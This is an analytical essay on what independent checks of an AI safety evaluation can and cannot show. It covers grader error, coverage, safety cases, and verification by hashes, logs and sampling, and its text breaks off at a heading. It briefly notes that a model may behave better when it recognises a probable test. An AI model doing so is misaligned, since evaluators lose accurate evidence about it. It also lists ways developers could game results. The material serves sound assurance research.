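# What checking an AI evaluation process can and cannot show about a model's safety

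## What an evaluation pipeline is and who vouches for it

An AI evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. A tester gives the model a set of tasks and scores its answers. Developers run these tests before they release a model and cite the results as evidence that it is safe enough to use. The evaluation pipeline consists of choosing a model version and a test, running the test, scoring the answers, reporting the result, and making a decision based on it.

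Outsiders seldom see an evaluation pipeline at work, so they look for somebody independent to vouch for it. Process assurance is independent confirmation that the tester followed the stated procedures and that the records of the work are true. Substantive safety evidence is evidence about the model's behaviour, its capabilities and the harm it is likely to do. A tester can follow a protocol exactly and still learn little about whether the model is dangerous, and a sloppy, badly documented test may turn up a real danger.

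Suppose a developer sends a new model 3,000 harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud or weapons, and records no harmful answers. An outside firm reviews the work and signs a statement that the developer ran the test as described. How much this statement tells a reader depends on where the pipeline can go wrong and which of those places the firm checked.

### One evaluation from start to finish

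The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, wrote *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) as a guide for outside testers. The guide covers tests of capability and excludes tests of refusal, like the 3,000 requests, but the two kinds of test share most of their machinery and most of their faults.

An evaluation starts with one version of a model. Developers keep adjusting a model before and after release, so the version that answered the 3,000 requests may not be the one customers get. In *Assessing AI*, Bogen (2025) asks auditors to disclose which version they examined.

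The software and settings around the model include the service that runs it, any standing instructions, the safety filters, and the amount of randomness in its answers. The tester may unknowingly get a damaged copy of the model if the provider stores it at lower numerical precision to save money or formats conversations wrongly. The Network warns that the effects are hard to spot in overall scores. A damaged model does badly on a capability test, which may lead someone to investigate, but a model too garbled to write usable instructions gets a perfect score on a refusal test.

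The next part of the pipeline is the task set, in this case the list of 3,000 requests. A model may do better on test items it was trained on than on new ones. If the developer trained its model to refuse these requests, or close copies of them, a clean result is weak evidence that the model will refuse new ones.

Elicitation is the effort a tester makes to draw out the most a model can do, for instance by rewording prompts or allowing longer reasoning. The Network wants testers to do this tuning on data separate from the items used for the reported result. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using two to five items for first exploration, 70–80% of the items for tuning and the remaining 20–30% for the reported result. It lists tuning on the reported items among the most common and consequential mistakes. That mistake usually raises a capability score. In tests with harmful requests, a tester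 can make a model look safer with less work by skipping elicitation and asking each question once in plain words.

Few developers will pay people to read every answer, so another AI model often does the scoring. For *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a test of whether disguised requests get past a model's safeguards, the best combination of graders tested still judged 16.4% of hazardous answers safe. It also flagged 37.9% of safe answers as hazardous, because its makers preferred false alarms to misses. On 3,000 harmless answers, a grader with that error rate would raise more than 1,100 false alarms. A recorded count of zero therefore suggests a much more lenient grader, which would tend to miss more harmful answers. Disguised requests are harder to grade than plain ones, so neither rate transfers directly to the invented case. A grader can also score the same answers differently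 on repeated runs. In *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a Tamil language model, one AI grader scored the same 100 replies four times, with randomness set to its minimum, and rated 57, 46, 49 and 52 of them usable.

Aggregation combines the separate scores into a headline figure. Suppose the developer sends the model each of 3,000 requests five times and counts a failure only when most of the five answers are harmful. A model that gave one harmful answer to each request would produce 3,000 harmful answers but have no failures counted. The Network mentions worst-case statistics as the better match for risk assessment.

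The developer then writes the report, and can choose the best of several runs to include. A reader can't detect this from the report alone, but could from full logs that label each run as debugging, development or final. The last step is the release decision. If nobody said beforehand what result would have stopped the release, almost any result can pass as good enough, which is why Bogen wants evaluators to set the acceptable range before they test.

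### What the signature adds

Without the firm's signature, a reader has only the developer's word. If the firm signs and did its job, the reader has good reason to believe that the named version received all 3,000 requests under the stated settings, that the stated grader scored the answers, and that the count of zero matches the records. It is then much less likely that the developer invented the result, secretly swapped models or left out some awkward answers. Selective reporting is also harder if the firm saw the logs of every run.

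The firm's check is useful, but it could catch only departures from the description of the test. A lenient grader, an easy list of requests or a majority rule that hides one harmful answer in five will pass if the developer wrote it into the protocol. To conclude from a faithful run that the model is safe, a reader needs further claims, each with its own evidence.

Accounting has a close parallel in the agreed-upon procedures engagement. Under *International Standard on Related Services 4400 (Revised)* (2020), issued by the IAASB, which sets international auditing standards, a practitioner carries out steps agreed with the client and reports factual results that someone else could objectively check. The practitioner gives no opinion, and readers draw their own conclusions. The client acknowledges that the steps suit the purpose, but the practitioner must decline the work if aware of facts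 showing that they don't. This rule stops a firm from signing off a test it knows is useless, but a firm without the expertise to recognise a useless test could still sign in good faith.

IAASB states that such an engagement is not an audit or any other kind of assurance. A strict accountant would therefore not call the signature on the 3,000 requests "assurance", although people who write about AI use the word freely for this sort of check. The distinction also matters in practice. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, uses "false assurance" for unjustified confidence, which can arise from misunderstanding. Its example is the common belief that a company's auditors vouch for the rest of the annual report as much as for the accounts. Readers could easily make much the same mistake about a signature printed beside the words "no harmful answers".

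### The words for checking, and who uses them how

Conformity assessment means showing that something meets specified requirements. Six of the seven definitions below paraphrase ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary that two international standards bodies maintain for laboratories, inspectors and certifiers. The seventh, the definition of assurance, comes from ICAEW.

| Term | Meaning | In the case of the 3,000 requests |
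|---|---|---|
| Testing | Determining a characteristic of something by a set procedure | Putting the requests to the model and counting harmful answers |
| Verification | Confirming that a claim about past events or results is true | Checking the developer's account of the run against the logs |
| Validation | Confirming that a claim about an intended use is plausible | Checking that the result supports release to the public |
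| Audit | Gathering information and judging objectively how far something meets requirements fixed beforehand | Comparing the developer's testing with a written protocol |
| Assurance | Giving a written conclusion, based on evidence and criteria, so that others can rely on information they did not prepare | An opinion that the developer's test report is fair |
| Certification | A third party's statement that a product, process, person or organisation meets requirements | A certificate for the developer's testing procedures |
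| Accreditation | A third party's statement that a checking body is competent, impartial and consistent | Formal recognition of the outside firm |

In these terms, the signature is a verification, but a reader deciding whether to trust the model wants something closer to a validation. A certificate might not help, because certificates for an organisation's procedures, a laboratory and a product cover different things.

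An outside firm is not necessarily independent. ISO/IEC call a check first-party when the provider of the thing being checked performs it, second-party when a user or buyer does, and third-party when the checker is independent of the provider and has no user interest. A consultant who acts for the developer and under its control still counts as first-party, so an outside firm's signature is third-party only if the developer does not control the firm's work.

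NIST, the US standards institute, defines verification and validation differently. Its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) takes its definitions from another ISO standard, on quality management. There, verification means checking that a product meets its specification, and validation means checking that it meets the needs of its intended use. So a developer that reports a model as "independently verified" might mean that somebody checked the test records, or that somebody checked the model against a requirement to refuse harmful requests. NIST remarked that even people in AI use some key terms inconsistently. In August 2026, it was still asking the public how to define testing, evaluation, verification and validation, with *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), its draft method for designing assessments.

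The terms "audit" and "assurance" cause the most trouble. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) use "audit" for an examination of a system's outcomes, mostly after deployment, to find what is wrong. They use "assurance" for work that covers both the outcomes and the process that produced them, continues throughout development and is meant to help the developer improve. An audit is one large component of assurance in this sense. They borrow the contrast from business accounting, but ICAEW describes the statutory audit as perhaps the most obvious example of an assurance engagement and does not distinguish the two terms by timing or attitude. ISO/IEC allow audits of processes and management systems, which the narrower usage would exclude. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses "auditing" in its title for assessments of safety and security practices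 at leading AI companies, at several levels of assurance, which Kim and colleagues would presumably call assurance. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that earlier authors used "audit" in the wider sense.

Their own method usefully separates process from outcome. Assessors interview everyone from an organisation's leaders to the people the system affects, and collect data, code and documents. They then give each stage of the system's life one grade for process and another for outcome, on a four-level scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". On whether a system fits the organisation, for example, a team can get the top process grade by working out how the system will fit into the business and getting approval for it. The team can still get the lowest outcome grade because the old way of working was better.

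Kim and colleagues tried the method on a document-tagging tool in a private firm and a housing-allocation tool in a public agency, and interviewed six experts about it. They call the evidence exploratory and write that a true test of effectiveness would need a long-term randomised study. They rely on what they call a widely accepted premise that design and governance shape a system's later behaviour, and do not try to show that good process causes good outcomes. The premise is reasonable, but their trials don't measure how strong the link is, which matters a great deal to anyone who has only the process grade to judge by.

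In *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021), the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) distinguished compliance assurance from risk assurance by the kind of question an assessor asks. Compliance assurance compares a system with an existing standard and requires an independent party. Risk assurance addresses open-ended questions about how a system works and what harm it might do. It depends on judgement, and independence is optional. CDEI complained that people use "audit" loosely for both, though its own lists also do so, placing compliance audits under compliance assurance and bias audits under risk assurance. It also warned against discussing compliance tools as though they could achieve loftier goals.

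The signature on the 3,000 requests looks like compliance assurance, but there may be no outside standard to comply with. In 2021 CDEI named the lack of commonly accepted standards as a main barrier. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments that ran until March 2026, still described consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge". Without a standard, the firm can compare the test with little except the developer's own description of it.

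*Purpose of Evaluation* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, suggests why such statements are appealing anyway. It separates checking a developer's claims from judging a system by independent criteria. Checking claims lends itself to yes-or-no findings, and US consumer protection law already offers remedies against false ones. A firm can confirm that a developer ran an evaluation with far more confidence than it can confirm that the system is safe.

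### Who wants such statements

Regulators want to know whether a developer has complied with the law, and a signed statement from an outside party can help them decide whether to investigate. According to IAASB, regulators, funding bodies and creditors already use agreed-upon procedures reports in other fields. A signed statement comes close to establishing compliance if the law requires the developer to run a stated test and report it honestly, but not if the law requires the developer to keep risk low.

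Buyers decide whether to purchase a system and what to let it do. NIST lists procurement specialists and business decision-makers among the users of evaluation reports. A hospital or a bank needs to know how the model will behave with its own staff and data, but the firm that checked the 3,000 requests did not look at either.

There is little evidence that insurers want evaluation results when they decide whether to cover a developer or its customers and at what price. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), a submission from a little-known organisation, asserts that underwriters increasingly use evaluation results. An underwriter has to estimate how often losses will happen and how large they will be, and a verified count of zero failures is a poor basis for either estimate if the grader's accuracy is unknown.

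A company's board must approve or stop a model's release and may have to defend that decision later. Directors can use a signature vouching for the evaluation to check what their staff tell them, and after an accident they can present it as proof of diligence. Only the first use bears on whether to release the model, and it helps only if the directors have some other reason to believe the evaluation could have caught a dangerous model.

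## The steps from a faithful test run to a safe model

Suppose the outside firm correctly confirmed that the developer sent the named model 3,000 harmful requests and recorded no harmful answers. A reader would still need four more claims to conclude that the model is safe enough to release.

| Claim | What it states | What a check of the process can confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | The stated test ran on the stated model by the stated protocol, and the developer reported all the results | The claim itself, if the firm sees full records |
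| Validity | The test measures the property its name refers to | That the developer studied the grader's errors and reported them correctly |
| Coverage | The tests search enough of the relevant hazards, hard enough, to support the conclusion | That the developer followed its method for listing hazards and spent the stated hours on attacks |
| Transfer | Behaviour under test matches behaviour in use | That the tested settings matched the product's on release day |
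| Acceptability | The risk that remains is below a limit someone has justified | That a person with the authority set a limit before the test |

A check of the process can establish whether the test was run faithfully. For the other claims, it can confirm that the developer did some relevant work, but someone still has to judge whether that work was good enough.

Examiners face much the same problem with people. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments* explains a framework by the measurement theorist Michael Kane, in which four inferences lead from a performance to a decision. Scoring turns the performance into a mark, generalisation treats the mark as typical of how the person does in test settings, extrapolation treats it as a guide to the real world, and implications turn it into a decision. Coverage roughly matches generalisation, transfer matches extrapolation, and acceptability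 matches implications. Kane's scoring step includes both fidelity and part of validity. They are worth separating for AI because an outside firm can settle fidelity much more easily than validity.

### How each claim can fail

An ordinary mix-up can break fidelity. For example, a developer tests Monday's version of a model, patches it on Tuesday because it refuses too many harmless questions, and puts Tuesday's version number in the report. The evidence for fidelity consists of records, such as a digital fingerprint of the model file, the settings and the logs of every run. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* proposes a machine-readable record that ties each score to such a fingerprint and to the log. In Zhao's example, an image classifier scores 0.85 for accuracy under a standard attack. The record can show that the score belongs to that classifier, but not whether accuracy under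 this attack is a good measure of robustness, which is a question of validity.

Suppose the version number is right and the logs are complete, but the grader counts any answer that opens with an apology as a refusal. The model apologises and then explains the fraud. Everyone followed the protocol and the log correctly records the grader's count of zero, but the test has counted apologies instead of refusals. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that using an AI judge adds a second model whose errors also need measuring. Experts can regrade a sample of the answers to find those errors. Testers can also run the test on a model they know to be dangerous and check that the model fails. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calls this a positive control, and writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests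 catch them.

Some failures of validity cannot be fixed by testing a model on more requests. A model may refuse because it recognises a harmful purpose, or because it reacts to words like "explosive". Either explanation would account for 3,000 refusals. Another 30,000 requests in the same wording would not show which is right, although rewording the requests might. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) give the general argument in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. They write about AI systems that make claims about people, such as a hiring tool that predicts who will leave a job early, which an employer might take as a measure of diligence. If o is everything observed and z is the hidden trait, any rule q(z | o) for inferring the trait gives a joint distribution p(o)q(z | o) that fits the observations exactly. Even perfect knowledge of p(o) therefore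 can't show which rule is right, and identifying it takes a different kind of evidence or a defensible assumption.

Coverage matters even if the developer has a flawless grader and varies the wording of its requests. Suppose 2,700 of the 3,000 requests concern fraud and only 300 concern weapons. A model that answers harmfully with probability p gets through n independent requests without a harmful answer with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a run with no harmful answers rules out higher rates with 95% confidence. The limit is about one in 1,000 for all 3,000 requests together, but about one in 100 for the 300 weapons requests alone, which is not very reassuring.

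The requests may also be less independent than they look. If the developer wrote 120 templates and made 25 versions of each, answers to versions of the same template might have a correlation of 0.1. A standard correction Kaur applies to such cases would then divide the sample size by 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so the 3,000 requests would carry about as much information as 880 independent ones.

No formula can account for a hazard that nobody listed or an attack that nobody tried. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) count comprehensive threat modelling (working out who could do what harm with a model) and adequate elicitation among the core assumptions behind AI evaluations. They judged that developers could not yet justify many of these core assumptions well, and wanted regulators to make developers state and defend them. Parnas (2011) made a similar point in slides on software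 certification, observing that one can certify that a review process was correct, but not that the reviewers found every error.

Test results may not carry over to real use, even after a broad and determined search for failures. For example, testers may question the bare model, while customers get it with web search and permission to send email. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) reports that search access affects a model's output. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that once a model takes actions, its answers alone are a poor basis for judging its safety, because harm also depends on what those actions lead to. A model may also behave better when it recognises a probable test. Even if the test closely matches real use on release day, the match may not last, because suppliers can update a model without telling the businesses that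 build on it. Lee, Zhu and colleagues raise this problem in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026).

A clean result limits the harm rate only for requests drawn in the same way as the test's, however large the sample. As Kaur explains, all the harmful answers could come from a kind of request that is very rare in the test but very common in use. Without some assumption linking test to use, the clean result sets no limit on harm in use. Better evidence that test results carry over to use comes from testing the product as customers receive it, replaying real requests, and monitoring the model after release.

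Finally, suppose the first four claims hold and the model gives a harmful answer once in 2,000 requests. It has a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 requests without giving one. If people send it ten million such requests a year, it will give about 5,000 harmful answers. The test result doesn't show whether that is tolerable. It might be for petty fraud that people could learn from any search engine, but for weapons a single answer could be too many.

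Safety engineers call the risk left after all precautions residual risk. They expect a named person or organisation, the risk owner, to accept it or spend more on reducing it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe the British rule that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets an owner stop when further precautions would cost grossly more than they gain. Engineers in other industries can derive specific requirements from regulations and standards, but the paper notes that frontier AI lacks such regulations and standards. An outside firm can confirm that a director signed for the residual risk, but it has little to compare the director's limit on acceptable risk with.

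Small doubts build up along a chain like this. If a reader is 90% sure of fidelity, and 90% sure of each later claim given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Complete certainty about fidelity raises it to 66%. The remaining 34% is the chance that the argument fails somewhere, not the chance that the model is dangerous, because a model can be safe even if the argument for its safety is flawed. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines how to combine such estimates for individual pieces of evidence into an estimate for the overall conclusion.

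### What a pass is worth

A calculation with invented figures shows how much process assurance can add. Before the test, the chance that a model is dangerous is 20%. A sound run of the test catches 60% of dangerous models and passes 95% of safe ones. In 15% of runs something goes wrong and the model passes whatever it is like, as can happen when a tester receives a copy too garbled to write usable instructions. Then:

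- Chance that a dangerous model passes: 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.40 = 0.49
- Chance that a safe model passes: 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.95 = 0.9575
- Chance that a model is dangerous, given a pass: (0.20 × 0.49) / (0.20 × 0.49 + 0.80 × 0.9575) = 0.098 / 0.864 = 11.3%

Perfect process assurance would detect every faulty run, and the tester would repeat it properly. The chance that a model is dangerous after passing would then be (0.20 × 0.40) / (0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.08 / 0.84 = 9.5%. With a better test that catches 95% of dangerous models, the chance would be 0.0385 / 0.8045 = 4.8% if the faulty runs were left in, and 0.01 / 0.77 = 1.3% if they were repeated properly. The table applies the same figures to 2,000 models, of which 400 are dangerous.

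| Test | Faulty runs | Dangerous models that pass | Safe models that pass | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 60% | 15% | 196 | 1,532 | 11.3% |
| Catches 60% | None | 160 | 1,520 | 9.5% |
| Catches 95% | 15% | 77 | 1,532 | 4.8% |
| Catches 95% | None | 20 | 1,520 | 1.3% |

With the weak test, 60 dangerous models pass because of faulty runs and 136 pass because the test misses them. Repeating the 60 faulty runs properly catches only 36 of those models, since the test misses the other 24. The strong test would catch 57 of the same 60. Correcting the faulty runs therefore reduces the number of dangerous models that pass by about a sixth with the weak test and by nearly three quarters with the strong one.

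A weak test therefore limits what process assurance can add. However carefully the firm works, a pass on the 60% test leaves a 9.5% chance of danger, twice the figure for the 95% test even with its faulty runs. A developer with a weak test would do better to improve the test first. Assurance adds more when the test is strong. If 15% of runs stay faulty, even a test that catches every dangerous model when run correctly would leave a 3.8% chance of danger after a pass, and only fixing the runs can lower that.

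A reader of a signed report usually can't tell which row of the table applies, because that requires knowing both the share of dangerous models the test flags and the share of safe ones. Kaur shows how much the second figure matters. If a test flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, a pass divides the odds of danger by nine. If it still flags 90% of dangerous models but also flags 85% of safe ones, a pass lowers the odds by only a third.

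The example assumes that faults are equally common for dangerous and safe models, but a developer with something to hide has more reason to leave a faulty run uncorrected. If 40% of runs on dangerous models were faulty, a pass on the weak test would leave a 14.3% chance of danger. Perfect assurance would still lower that chance to 9.5%, so it would help more than in the original example.

A pass is also slight evidence that the run was faulty, because faulty runs always pass. In the first row of the table, 300 of the 1,728 passes (17.4%) come from faulty runs, compared with 15% of all runs. The effect can be much larger. *Just-in-Time Certification* (Rushby, 2007) describes work on software in which, under some starting beliefs, a longer series of tests without failures can lower confidence in whatever judges the tests instead of raising confidence in the system.

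*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) treats a more general version of the problem. Let X be a catastrophe, and let A mean that the argument against it is sound. Then P(X) = P(X | A)P(A) + P(X | not A)P(not A). Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the real chance is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. Ord and colleagues count an argument as sound if its theory is adequate, the model built on that theory is adequate and the calculations are correct. A faulty test run is most like a calculation error. Process assurance makes such errors rarer, but it would not remove a mistaken theory of what the test measures.

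### Arguing for safety and arguing for the evidence

A safety case sets out, step by step, why people can accept the risk of using a system for a stated purpose, and backs each step with evidence. Britain formally introduced the method for its nuclear industry in 1965. In one common format, described by Lee and colleagues, a claim is a true-or-false statement, the evidence is material such as test results, and the argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) requires the main claim to be about the outcome, that the system is safe enough, so a statement that the developer used state-of-the-art tests would not qualify.

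Hawkins and Kelly argue in *A Structured Approach to Selecting and Justifying Software Safety Evidence* that a claim has to be specific before anyone can judge the evidence for it. If a model gives no harmful answers to 3,000 independent requests, that is more than enough to show that it answers fewer than one in 100 such requests harmfully, but far from enough to show that it never does. *AssuranceOps*, by DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, gives the example of an autonomous ship that must navigate safely in fog. Its developers would have to show that the vision system copes with poor visibility and that the navigation system stays reliable in those conditions. Training, releasing and monitoring the vision model without problems would not be enough to show this.

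In 2011, Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues complained in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* that safety cases mixed two kinds of argument, which made them long and rambling and their weak points easy to miss. They proposed writing a safety argument and a separate confidence argument. Every claim in the safety argument must be about the system or its parts and bear on how a hazard could lead to harm. The confidence argument gives the reasons for believing the safety argument. Writers attach a part of it to each inference, item of evidence and piece of background information, such as a list of hazards, explaining why the reader should believe that step, what remains unknown, and why the unknowns are tolerable.

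Their example is an imaginary insulin pump. Its safety argument covers too much insulin, too little insulin, electric shock, infection and allergic reactions. The confidence argument addresses whether that list is complete and whether the design document describes the pump accurately. A patient might have altered the pump, for instance, or a word processor might have corrupted the document.

Process evidence belongs mainly in the confidence argument, where Hawkins and colleagues expect claims about test plans, tools and version control. They ask whether each item of evidence is trustworthy and whether it is appropriate to the claim, and they say trustworthiness is generally easier to argue. Their list of ways software testing can mislead shows why appropriateness matters. A good check of the process should catch some of the listed problems, such as testers departing from the procedure, testing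 the wrong version or corrupting the results. But it could easily miss others, such as badly chosen test cases, thin coverage or a faulty method of judging the answers.

A short safety case for the 3,000-request example might start from the claim that the model, released as a public chat assistant, adds no more than an agreed amount of risk from fraud and weapons. Its main parts could look like this:

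| Safety argument: claim about the model or its safeguards | Evidence | Confidence argument: why rely on this evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model rarely gives usable help with fraud | No harmful answers to 2,700 requests | The firm's signature; the grader's measured error rate; a comparison of the requests with real attempts at fraud |
| The model can't give a novice useful help with weapons | No harmful answers to 300 requests; failed attempts by specialists to get such help | The firm's signature for the 300 requests; the specialists' skill and hours; their success against a positive control |
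| Filters and monitoring stop most of what gets through | Tests of the filters; incident reports after release | Records showing that the tested filters are the ones in use; a check that staff notice planted incidents |
| The remaining risk is below the agreed limit | Estimates of how many harmful requests will arrive and what damage an answer could do | The sources of the estimates; outside review of the limit and the reasons for it |

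Even with the signature, the test results in the first two rows depend on the grader's error rate and on how well the requests represent real ones. The signature provides no evidence for the last two rows, because the firm did not look at the filters or the limit.

Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), in *Software safety*, also use process evidence to support test results rather than to support a safety claim directly. In their example, software must prevent the premature launch of a missile, and test results support the claim that it does. A separate argument supports the test results on the grounds that the testers were qualified and independent of the designers, that the test cases covered every defined safety requirement, and that the tests ran on the final code. Habli and colleagues see a "large inductive gap" between confidence in how people developed software and the low failure rate the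 software needs to achieve. They would narrow it with an explicit argument about the software itself.

A safety case can also become a formality. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) lists several weaknesses of current practice, including confirmation bias, writing arguments after the fact, and treating the case as paperwork. The two-part structure makes a missing reason easier to spot, but only if someone looks for it.

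### When a good process is evidence of safety

One objection is that this undervalues process. Feakins and colleagues argue that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development, and that the absence of crashes in testing is a small part of the case for their safety. They criticise AI safety cases for relying too much on developers finding no problems just before release. Habli and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take 114,155 years of testing to show that software fails less than once in a billion hours, the standard for the most critical aircraft software. Many software standards prescribe a development process because nobody can measure such low rates directly.

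The objection is right about development. Removing weapons material from a model's training data could make the model less dangerous, and evidence that the developer did so belongs in the safety argument. But keeping good logs of a test does not change the model. The firm that checked the 3,000 requests looked only at the testing, so its sign-off is not evidence that the model was designed carefully.

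Even a development process needs a track record before following it is good evidence of safety. Rushby writes that certification by prescribed methods can be very effective where long experience supports the methods and each system closely resembles the last, but that it suits novel systems less well. Suppose a factory has made 10,000 pressure valves by one procedure and two have failed. Proof that the next valve was made by the same procedure is strong evidence that it is safe, perhaps stronger than any quick test of that valve. A buyer can use the record to estimate how often the procedure produces a dangerous valve, and process assurance gives the buyer reason to apply that estimate to the new valve. If the factory changes the alloy or the customer doubles the pressure, the record is weaker evidence about the new valve, however faithfully the workers followed the procedure.

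Conventional software has had process standards for decades, and people who study them still disagree about how much they achieve. Habli and colleagues quote one engineer who denied that carefully following a good process necessarily delivers the intended level of safety. Another tentatively concluded that the evidence did not support the assumption that stricter processes produce software that fails less often. Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford, in *On Software Certification*, want certification to focus on the software product, as it does for baby walkers, which certifiers put through precisely defined tests with measurable outcomes. According to *The role of certification in the safety demonstration of COTS EDDs*, engineers in the nuclear industry traditionally took compliance with accepted practice to imply adequate safety, but have moved towards stating specific safety claims and supporting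 them with evidence. Kelly (2014), in *Software Certification*, considers it sensible to combine the two approaches, since standards contain experience that someone writing a safety case might otherwise ignore.

Unlike the valve factory, AI developers may change the training data, the methods and the tools a model can use from one release to the next, and they discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. They could still build a record by publishing how the models that passed a given test behaved after release, including those that caused harm. With enough cases, and a test that stayed the same, outsiders could begin to estimate how often a model that passes turns out to be dangerous.

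## What can be verified about a test run

An outside firm that signs off on the 3,000-request test vouches for several separate facts, and it may have excellent evidence for some and none for others. Fidelity breaks down into six checkable statements.

| Statement | Ways to check it | What the checks leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The developer tested the named model | A fingerprint of the model file; proof from hardware or cryptography that this file produced the answers | With a fingerprint alone, whether the developer loaded that file for the run |
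| Customers get the same model | The same fingerprint in the live service; spot checks of live answers | Filters, instructions and tools around the model; the next update |
| The test used the stated requests and code | Fingerprints of both, deposited before the run | Bugs in the code; whether the model had trained on the requests |
| The settings matched the protocol | Configuration records; direct tests of the running system | Settings that nobody thought to list |
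| The developer reported every run | Run numbers from an outsider; logs that expose tampering | Runs on computers outside the logging system |
| The scores follow from the transcripts | Recalculating the total; grading a sample again | Whether the grader is right |

Many of these checks take little effort, but most work only if somebody sets them up before the run. A firm that arrives a month later can check only what the developer happened to keep.

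### Fixing the plan and the records

The fingerprints in the table are hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, which is 64 characters long for the common SHA-256 function. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single digit in the file gives a completely different one. The function is also designed to make it impractical to build a different file with the same hash. A developer can therefore publish the hash of a secret model or a secret list of requests without revealing either. When the firm later sees the file, it computes the hash again and compares it with the published one. A match shows that the file is the one the developer hashed, but not that the developer loaded it when the run started.

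Registering the protocol before the run commits the developer to a plan. The developer writes down the model's hash, the requests, the standing instructions, the amount of randomness, the grader, the number of times it will send each request, the rule for combining the answers and the grounds for discarding a run. It deposits this document, or only a hash of it if the contents are secret, with an outsider who records the date. After the run, the firm compares the report with the deposit. A developer that registered a plan to count any one harmful answer out of five as a failure can't quietly switch to a majority rule after seeing the results.

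Registering a protocol does not stop the developer from first running the test in private and adjusting the model or the requests until the result looks good. The developer could also register ten protocols and report only the one with the most flattering result, unless the register is public and the developer has to account for every entry.

A tamper-evident log makes later changes to a run's records detectable. The program hashes each entry together with the hash of the entry before it, so that hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ). If someone later turns a harmful answer to request 1,204 into a refusal, h₁₂₀₄ changes, and so does every hash after it. The developer could still hide the change by recomputing those hashes, so it sends the latest hash to an outsider as the run proceeds, say after every 100 requests. Once the outsider has the hash for request 1,300, changing request 1,204 produces a hash that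 doesn't match it. But the log can't reveal that an entry was false from the start, or that the program never wrote one.

To detect dropped runs, the outside firm also issues a number before each run and expects a result for every number, including runs that crashed. If run 7 has no result, the firm can ask why. This method cannot detect a run that the developer started without asking for a number, because that run leaves no gap in the sequence.

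### Watching the run and repeating it

If a developer has the right model file, a witness can confirm that the test uses it. The witness hashes the file, watches an engineer load it, checks the settings on the running system and keeps a separate copy of the log. If the test requests are secret, the witness can bring them on the day so the developer can't train on them beforehand.

Witnessing a test run works best when the model runs on a machine in front of the witness. If the requests go to a distant server, the witness sees only the answers. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) describes how a dishonest provider could replace an expensive model with a cheaper, weaker one. In a refusal test, a dishonest developer might substitute a more cautious model.

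The firm can also repeat part of the run. It should choose the sample at random after the developer has sealed the log, since a developer that knew the sample in advance could record only those answers accurately. Suppose the firm repeats 300 of the 3,000 requests. If the developer falsified 30 answers, the chance that the sample misses all of them is about 0.9³⁰, or 4%. If it falsified one, the chance of missing it is 90%. The sample is therefore likely to reveal falsification if many answers were changed, but likely to miss a single changed answer, even one about weapons.

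Randomness makes the comparison harder, because a model may word its answer differently each time, or refuse a request that it gave a harmful answer to before. The firm can instead give the model the request together with the logged answer and record the probability the model assigns to each successive word. An answer from a different model will usually contain some words that this one would hardly ever produce. An answer from a very similar model, such as last week's version, would be harder to tell apart this way.

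*TOPLOC* is a more sensitive method that compares the numbers a model computes internally while producing an answer. The provider sends a compact fingerprint of these numbers, and a checker with a copy of the model computes them again. The fingerprint is a kind of hash that gives similar results for similar inputs. This is necessary because two chips may round the same calculation differently, and even the smallest difference would completely change an ordinary hash. In its makers' experiments on several kinds of hardware, TOPLOC detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, with no false alarms. These experiments do not show whether it would work against someone who had studied the method and was trying to defeat it.

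Scores are easier to check than answers. Anyone with the transcripts can recalculate the total, and the firm can run the stated grader on them again. The firm should allow for some differences between runs, because an AI grader can be inconsistent. If the new scores roughly match the old ones, the developer reported its grader's output honestly. A match doesn't show that the grader is accurate, because a grader that counts apologies as refusals will do so again on the second run.

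Repeating the run or using TOPLOC requires a copy of the model, which few developers will give to an outside firm because it is their most valuable file. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses repeating work in a data centre that all parties trust not to leak, and calls such a facility "a tall order". Two other technologies are meant to let an outsider check a model without seeing it.

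### Trusted execution environments

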